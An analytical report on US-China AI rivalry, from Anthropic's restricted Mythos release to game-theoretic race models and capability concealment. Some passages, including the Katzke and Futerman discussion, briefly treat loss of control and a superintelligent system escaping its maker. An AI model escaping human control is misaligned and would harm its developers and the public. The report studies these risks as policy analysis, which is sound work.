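Offensive AI is very hard to tell from defensive AI. Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding software flaws. It found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. An attacker would run the same search but not patch the flaw. Even a foreign government that knew exactly what the model could do would therefore not know how its owner intended to use it.

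Data centres pose a similar problem. Jervis observed that governments were more alarmed by a railway with no commercial value, because only an army could want it. Almost every large AI data centre has commercial value, but the same chips can serve a company's customers and a country's armed forces. Washington cites the military use to justify restricting chip sales to China (The Straits Times, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A new data centre therefore reveals little about a country's intentions, since both a peaceful country and one preparing for war would build it.

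It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that dams, power systems and other critical infrastructure often run on outdated software, and that Mythos can chain flaws together to take over a whole system. Old software is slow to fix, so a model that finds flaws quickly probably helps attackers there. A software company that can ship a patch overnight may gain more from AI than its attackers do. Early evidence is mildly encouraging, although successful spying can stay hidden for a long time. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, writes that vulnerability reports had reached record levels since June but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in cyberattacks.

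For a country with old systems and no access to the best models, this looks like Jervis's doubly dangerous world. A country with modern systems and early access is better off because it can defend itself, even though it still can't read its rival's intentions. In April 2026, China was closer to the first position and the United States to the second. Jervis's table doesn't cover cases where the balance differs between the two rivals, although he discusses a similar contrast after the Napoleonic Wars between Britain, which the sea protected, and Austria, which was surrounded.

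The theory fits AI poorly in some other ways. Jervis used "offence" to mean the ability to destroy an army and take territory. A cyberattack might black out a city, but it cannot take territory, and both countries would still have nuclear weapons. Jervis thought that mutual nuclear deterrence worked much like a strong defence, since neither side had to match every increase in the other's forces. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt with cyber operations or attacks directed by AI. Falling behind in AI should therefore be less catastrophic, at least until AI helps one side find the other's missile submarines. A state that built battleships too quickly wasted money, but one that develops AI too quickly also risks losing control of it.

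### One turn of the spiral

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in a highly defensive way. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the general public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes how they could use the model to scan their own networks and fix flaws before these became public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, likewise reports that the company wanted to give defenders more time.

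China-based staff of the consulting firm IDC pointed out, in an analysis translated by ChinaTalk, that Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals use many of the open-source programs and operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn about the flaws and fix them quickly, but Chinese companies had to search for the flaws themselves, so their systems would stay exposed for longer.

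Chinese officials took a little longer to worry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that they at first suspected American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. By May they had begun to fear that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remained vulnerable.

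In one early response, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the Mythos model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and they refused. The New York Times reported that the request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. But a government would have made the same request whether it wanted to patch its own networks or break into someone else's, so US officials could not infer China's intentions from the request alone.

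In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign entities anywhere in the world. On 24 June, the Chinese security company 360 presented one tool that searches for software flaws and another that automates defence. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. He compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and said that China needed an equivalent deterrent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. He also saw the American export order as an attempt to keep a monopoly.

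Zhou sells security software, so he has a reason to exaggerate both the threat and his answer to it. 360 said its tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, and Zhou put Chinese models 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic capability. But officials seem to have shared his worry. According to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, people familiar with the matter said officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes.

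Zhou said openly that such tools could serve both defence and attack. So from Washington's perspective, a Chinese company had responded to an American defensive programme by building a tool that could find vulnerabilities in American software.

American officials had other reasons for suspicion, and their next actions were only loosely linked to 360's tools. After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model that reportedly rivalled some of the best American ones, Bessent floated sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry responded by promising "all necessary measures". On 8 September, three US security agencies said that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of data that models process, from American models. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that the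 agencies thought the Chinese government might have known.

Within days, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese critical infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also called AI a new track of great-power rivalry, according to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*.

### What a shared rule would have changed

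In April 2026 the American and Chinese governments had no agreed way to interpret a restricted AI release. The Chinese government had to guess whether Anthropic was being careful, exaggerating or trying to exclude China.

An agreed definition of which models to restrict would have made the guess easier. That summer Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how powerful and risky they were. The account often signals official thinking, according to The Business Times. Its proposal was fairly close to what Anthropic had already done with Mythos. If the two governments had already agreed that models with Mythos's level of hacking ability belong in a restricted tier, Beijing could have treated Anthropic's decision to restrict it as routine. However, a definition would not have fixed any flaws in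 Chinese software.

A duty to give notice would have dealt with that problem more directly. When a developer's model found a serious flaw in software that both countries used, the developer would have to send the fix to both at the same time, which it could do without sharing the model. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues in DigiChina's forum that Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. But a report of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker, so American officials would want the notice to arrive only with the patch. Even so, this rule would probably have helped most, because Chinese analysts were complaining mainly about being left to find and fix the flaws alone.

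A limit on use, such as a promise by the two governments not to turn such models on each other's power grids or hospitals, would have helped less. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, thinks neither country is likely to give up its ability to use AI for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Each side would also have had trouble telling whether the other was keeping the promise.

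None of these rules would have removed the American suspicion that China wanted Mythos as a weapon. A notice rule might have reduced it a little, because a Chinese organisation that already received the patches would have had less defensive reason to ask for the model.

### Whether there is a race

Arbel and Tokson, law professors, think the idea of an AI race is mistaken because they see no finish line in AI. A country could win a military competition for good only by conquering its rival, forcing it to submit or permanently stopping its research.

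Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks too easily for a leader to stay far ahead. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. But the release showed other developers that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. On this view, a country that speeds up its own progress also speeds up its rival's. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they attribute this to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

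An important argument about the security dilemma is that talk of an AI race helps to create one. When either government announces that it is investing to win, the other takes this as a sign of aggression and invests more. The first government then sees that investment as further evidence that the race is real.

They argue convincingly that the race has no finish line, but even a temporary lead can be dangerous. Six months of being able to find security holes in the other country's power grid would be enough to do a lot of harm. Technology may also leak to rivals more slowly. Founder Park, a Chinese technology outlet that ChinaTalk translates, argues that trailing companies will struggle to copy a flagship model once its developer stops offering it to the public. Beijing worried about its networks because of what Mythos could do, and probably would have worried even if nobody in Washington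 had called AI a race.

The most serious problem for Arbel and Tokson's argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. The first country to achieve it might keep widening its lead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up once they reach the same stage. They may be right, but a government that sees even a modest chance that they are wrong has a reason to hurry.

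Aleksei Turobov of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy objects to the focus on two countries. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents issued over a decade by nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. He and his colleagues found similar priorities almost everywhere, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and security cooperation, although they had expected the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to have split these bodies. Turobov concludes that Western governments are overlooking the rules that the rest of the world is already building.

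This is a good reason not to treat every question about AI as a question about the United States and China, but it explains less about the spiral over Mythos. Policy documents record what institutions say they want, and an African Union declaration on accountability doesn't make a Chinese power company's software safer. But it would help to apply Turobov's argument that countries can cooperate if their rules achieve the same result, even when the rules look quite different. Washington and Beijing could probably agree that a patch must reach both countries without agreeing on how each should regulate its developers.

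Werbach, of the University of Pennsylvania, questions whether the two countries want the same thing from AI. He thinks leading Chinese developers are less focused than American ones on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and that China treats AI as a means to economic growth and other ends. The Trump administration treats AI as a contest that it can and should win. If Werbach is right, American officials overestimate how hard China is racing, and better information would calm them.

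Werbach was writing in November 2025, when the evidence about China's intentions was already mixed. Two months earlier, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had said publicly that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Werbach also quotes a Chinese policy document that calls AI "a new focus of international competition". Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has since said that China is pushing for leadership in AI because it will never let any country dominate the technology. These statements make it hard for an American official to rely on China's lack of interest in superintelligence, though they don't prove that the Chinese government is racing towards it.

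### Fear or ambition

According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Jervis's theory explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up competing. If one state wants to dominate the other, they compete because their goals are incompatible, and reassurance may only give the more ambitious state an opportunity.

American officials often sound frightened. Bessent said on 8 September that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won and that nothing else would matter. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb said something very similar about the Soviet Union. Bessent may have been exaggerating, since The Straits Times suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. But Quaggin (2026) reports in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* that American officials were already casting the two countries in those roles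 in June. People who see a rival that way are unlikely to believe its reassurances.

Fear of attack can't be the whole explanation for American competition with China over AI. Even if Washington were certain that China would never use AI to attack it, it would probably still try to lead. In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the White House set a goal of "global dominance" and expected whoever had the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain economic as well as military benefits. In the summer of 2026 a White House spokesperson spoke of widening the gap "between America and the rest of the world", most of which poses no threat to the United States. China, if similarly reassured, would presumably keep competing too, for growth and influence.

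Some of the competition falls between the two. Jervis describes leaders who believe they are safe only if the other side is insecure, and he considers the dilemma almost insoluble in such cases. A policy of staying a year ahead of China for safety's sake comes close to this. Even if the American government wants only security, China cannot have the same kind at the same time.

The fear about exposed networks is different, because both countries run much of the same software and both become safer when someone fixes its flaws. Here the security dilemma seems real, and a modest rule could ease it without either government giving up hope of leading. The contest over who has the best models involves much more plain rivalry. A rule that fixed which country ranked first would leave the other unsatisfied, even if neither still feared an attack.

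## What formal models of the race show

A government deciding whether to race must weigh what it would gain by getting ahead, how likely a disaster is, and whether its rival would hold back too. Game theorists have built small mathematical models of this choice, in which each side picks the action that serves it best given what it expects the other to do. The models are useful for working out what an agreement would have to change, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, and several of their numbers are guesses. In some models, a government would break an agreement whenever it could get away with it, so penalties are essential, while in others it would keep the agreement as long as it was confident that its rival was doing the same.

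### Two dilemmas

A common argument for racing is that if we don't build powerful AI, they will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this argument and points out that it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

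| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs. Both countries therefore race and get 1, although each would get 10 if both paused.

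Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks) is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Their payoffs differ from those above only in what a country gets by racing alone. (Their printed table seems to list the column player's payoff first; this one uses the usual order.)

| Trust dilemma | China pauses | China races |
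|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this model, each country wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer the mutual pause, but they could still get stuck in the race.

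*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives a simple test for whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. It assumes that both countries suffer the harm from a disaster if either one accelerates. A country's gain from accelerating is the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the expected harm from a disaster, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

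Suppose accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and first place is worth 10 points more than second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 4 points. Governments that put the expected loss from accelerating at 3 points will race, while those that put it at 5 could agree to hold back. Much of the dispute over whether a treaty is possible is therefore about the size of these quantities.

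### Cutting corners to win

A developer can also continue but take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice, and much later work builds on it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

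The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won implies an enmity close to 1. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, because skipping precautions gains a team little when capabilities vary widely.

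Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the safety levels, capped at 1, for two teams and the chance of disaster calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Safety level | Disaster if μ = 1, *e* = 1 | Disaster if μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Disaster if μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
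| Nobody's capability | μ ÷ 2*e* | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | Own capability ÷ (1 + *e*) | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Leader: gap ÷ *e* | 67% | 42% | 42% |

With no information, each team expects to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety level slightly wins more often, but it also risks a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at the safety level in the table.

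A team that knows only its own capability can choose its level of precaution to match. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team cuts its precautions because it has little chance otherwise. Most of the danger comes from races in which every team turns out to be weak.

When every team's capability is public, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity at 1, the leader has to cut its precautions until its rival couldn't overtake it even with no precautions at all. A leader ahead by 0.1 therefore keeps a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it were ahead by 1, it could be completely safe.

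Knowing more about a rival can raise the danger. When two teams learn that they are nearly equal in capability, each cuts its precautions in response to the other, even if both would have been fairly careful without that information. Learning that the gap is large has the opposite effect, so public information isn't always the worst condition. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, disaster is less likely if everything is public than if each team knows only its own capability.

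Adding competitors usually makes the outcome worse. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the table rises to 80%. This matters for the United States because its several leading developers compete with each other as well as with China.

The no-information condition is the safest in the model but hard to create. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably argue that researchers knew what resources they had but not which route would lead to powerful AI. That argument is harder to make about companies that regularly publish their models' test scores.

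### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model but adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, sets how strongly performance determines who wins. The leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where exp is the exponential function. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

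The two papers agree that enmity makes a race more dangerous and that teams take the fewest risks when they don't know even their own capability. In both, public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge when bitter rivals compete in a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that luck can reverse this last result. In their main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes safer once *m* falls below about 6. At that point a team with a lead of 0.2 still wins 77% of the time, so public information can be safer even when the leading team usually wins.

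Close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners when a small lead guarantees little, so they quickly become more careful as luck matters more. A state that knows only that it is weak responds more slowly. Openness may also add little danger, even in a decisive race. With the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public.

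Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

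Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile race to illustrate the role of information. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders might have prevented a dangerous race if they had credibly shown how few missiles they had.

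The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close contest, which led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme.

These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they don't test it very well, because they were chosen as illustrations and because building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions with each one. For AI, the missile case suggests that a country can provoke its rival by exaggerating its own progress, and Sputnik suggests that an accurate announcement can do the same.

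Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This seems closer to frontier AI, since the company in second place also trains and runs powerful models. The danger is greater in these races because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and can still suffer from the other's carelessness.

### When catastrophe is far worse than losing

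Both of these models fix the value of a disaster at 0, so at maximum enmity it is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be much worse than losing, even between the bitterest rivals. They model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The outcome depends on four quantities:

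- the capability gap, which is the leader's advantage in its ability to build superintelligence;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of loss of control, *C*, measured against the value of a safe win, which can be greater than 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result more random and so works like the inverse of decisiveness.

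This example, simplified for this report, uses Roussel and colleagues' payoffs. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If either country races, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. Two equal countries that make the same choice each win half the time. If one races and the other pauses, the one that races wins 90% of the time.

If the winner takes all (*W* = 1), a country that races alone has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 90% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*, or 0.765 − 0.15*C*. Each cell in the table gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one.

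| Worked example, *W* = 1 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15*C*; 0.765 − 0.15*C* |
| **US races** | 0.765 − 0.15*C*; 0.085 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C*; 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If one country pauses, the other does better by racing only if 0.765 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, which requires *C* to be below about 1.77. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a trust dilemma above it, meaning that mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable.

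If second place is worth half as much as first (*W* = 0.5), mutual pause gives each country 0.75 and racing alone gives 0.8075 − 0.15*C*, so the threshold falls to about 0.38. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be tolerable therefore needs to fear catastrophe much less for a mutual pause to be attractive.

Mutual racing stays stable however large *C* is. If a country is sure its rival will race, it faces the 15% risk whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which players race however large the disaster would be. Convincing both governments that AI is dangerous may therefore not stop them from racing if each still expects the other to race.

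Roussel and colleagues' own model is a little more hopeful because a catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced. A state that pauses and still wins has prevented the disaster. They identify four possible "worlds" by which outcomes are stable:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Preemption:** both states race, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust:** mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable.
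- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.

The appendix gives the values of *C* that separate these worlds. Let *s* be the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85 in the paper), and let *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ be the boost from racing. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause in these cases:

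- If its rival pauses, it pauses when *C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *q* − 1.
- If its rival races, it pauses when *C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *q* − 1.

The next table applies these formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, for two equal states and for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | Equal states | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
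| Preemption | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Subversion | Does not occur | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

For equal states, a pause becomes possible at close to the 1.77 of the simpler example. Greater uncertainty lowers this threshold, and if σ is 0.2, the Trust world begins at 0.76. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that states take fewer risks when performance poorly predicts who will win.

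When one side has a clear lead, it would rather pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and can then avoid the catastrophe. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. On these numbers, an American government that believed it had a large lead and that the danger was serious should slow down first. President Trump concluded nearly the opposite from the lead he claimed.

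The laggard may be less reckless than the Subversion world suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that "pauses" can still win the race, so pausing must mean continuing development in some very safe way. The same is true in the simplified example. A complete halt would produce no winner, and a leader that stopped completely would eventually lose its lead. The argument for the leader to pause first therefore supports slow, careful development more than a moratorium.

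The 15% is a guess that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which, for example, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were judging the future of AI in general, so their answers don't measure how much extra risk a race would add. The threshold for *C* depends heavily on this guess. In the simplified example with *W* = 1, the threshold is 7.1 at a 5% risk, 1.77 at 15%, and 0.43 at 30%.

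Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. But the game depends on what the two governments believe. Trump said in September that the warnings are a hoax. Someone who believes that puts the risk near zero, so racing is the better choice for them whatever the value of *C*.

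### How sure each side has to be

In a trust dilemma, a government's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause. In the simplified example with *W* = 1 and *C* = 3, a country that pauses instead of racing gains 0.185 if the other pauses and loses 0.34 if the other races. The possible loss is nearly twice the possible gain, so the country should pause only if it is at least 65% sure that the other will.

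If *C* is 6, the gain from pausing together rises to 0.635 and the loss stays the same, so the country needs to be only 35% sure. Reducing what the winner takes also lowers the required confidence, to about 30% when *C* is 3 and *W* is 0.5.

Verification has to supply this confidence. Inspectors need to make a rival's compliance likely enough that pausing is the better choice, but they don't need to prove compliance. The likelihood required depends on each government's view of the danger. If Washington thinks *C* is 3 and Beijing thinks it is 6, the same inspection could satisfy Beijing and leave Washington unconvinced. Verification can't make an agreement work if either government thinks *C* is below 1.77, because that government would want to race even if it were certain its rival had paused.

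Katzke and Futerman think each country needs only a little confidence that the other will hold back. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Such an advantage would also require very fast progress, which makes loss of control more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower would threaten its own maker if it escaped control. Even a successful project would give a few people enough power to endanger American democracy. Because racing is so dangerous, they argue, both countries would much rather hold back.

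With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table, a country should cooperate if it is at least 11% sure that the other will. They conclude that even very imperfect verification could be enough, and that there may be little need for enforcement.

But these payoffs understate the danger of pausing alone. A country that pauses while its rival races gets 0, only 1 point less than if both raced. If superintelligence gave the winner a decisive military advantage, the country that had paused would be at its rival's mercy. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, the confidence a country needs that its rival will also pause rises from 11% to 72%.

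One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports the same conclusion. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control, it goes ahead. Given the 10% risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. They would reply that the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which make racing worse. That is fair, but the confidence required then depends heavily on how likely those dangers are.

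The case for racing can't simply assume that a rival will race whatever happens. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists among the main assumptions of those who want the United States to race that some other actor is already racing or probably will. In a trust dilemma, this assumption can make itself true, because if each government treats it as certain that the other will race, both will race, even if they would have preferred to stop.

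### Rivals who can respond

Most of these models unrealistically treat each country as a single player that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has to think about the next election, which may reward policies that harm the country in the long run. AI companies have their own interests too, and a government that promised a pause would have to make them comply.

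Repeated choices can make restraint easier. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, each with some chance that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country can develop AI carefully and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If both governments expect AGI very soon, the threat is weaker because little time remains to punish cheating.

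The threat also works only if each side can notice the other's cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop for good at any time. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

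Fudenberg and Koh consider how trust affects this result by supposing that each firm might face a rival that will never stop. Firms always race when they have little trust in each other and almost always stop when they have a great deal. In between, both outcomes are possible, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm may keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Detection then has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile.

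These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't respond to what those rivals do next. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can then stop or continue. An inspection that confirms restraint without revealing how close the two sides are might therefore avoid much of the danger, although it could be hard to tell a very small project from a well-hidden one.

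*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again, which is closer to the pacing that AI companies proposed in September. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed. If the danger from running ahead is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is moderate, both pacing and racing are stable. If it is high, pacing is still stable but all-out racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

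Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of capability research, and pacing becomes stable once the hazard reaches 0.5 per unit of time. If safety research advanced at 90% of that maximum speed, pacing would become stable at a hazard of 0.1, because a firm pacing itself to safety research would give up much less growth. The players in the model are profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

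In another version of the analysis, each firm sees its rival's new AI model only when the rival deploys it. If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay before deployment, and if the danger is high enough, pacing survives any delay. At moderate levels of danger, pacing may survive only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats in secret build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds.

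## Why governments and companies hide advances

Pacing is harder to sustain if a developer can build a large lead in secret, and no international rule prevents this. A government or company with a new AI capability decides for itself whether to show or hide it. Showing it may deter a rival, attract investors or improve the terms of an agreement, but hiding it gives rivals less to copy and less time to respond. Under the present rules, hiding an important advance is usually safer where possible, although American and Chinese developers still reveal a great deal.

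### The choice between hiding and showing

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight costly wars when they could divide the stakes peacefully. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war over the whole sum would cost each $20. If both know their chances of winning are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would accept any split that gives each at least $30. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no split gives both that much.

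The two states could correct their estimates by comparing what they know about their forces, but both have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the other side can't prepare. Announcements alone don't help much, because if a state demanded less whenever its rival claimed to be strong, every rival would make the claim and the state would learn nothing. Fearon argues that an informative signal has to burden the sender enough that a weaker state might not want to send it.

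Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. The same reasoning applies to bargaining over limits on AI, where each government's terms depend on how well it expects to do without a deal.

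Some capabilities stop working once the other side knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability. Green and Long suggest that governments ask whether they could replace a capability if they lost it and how easily a rival could counter it.

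In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a way to interfere with Soviet command systems. It kept this secret because the capability was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly cheaply. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, by contrast, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio. It had other ways to listen, and Soviet forces would have been slow to change their procedures. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry gain more from showing such capabilities than most earlier scholars thought.

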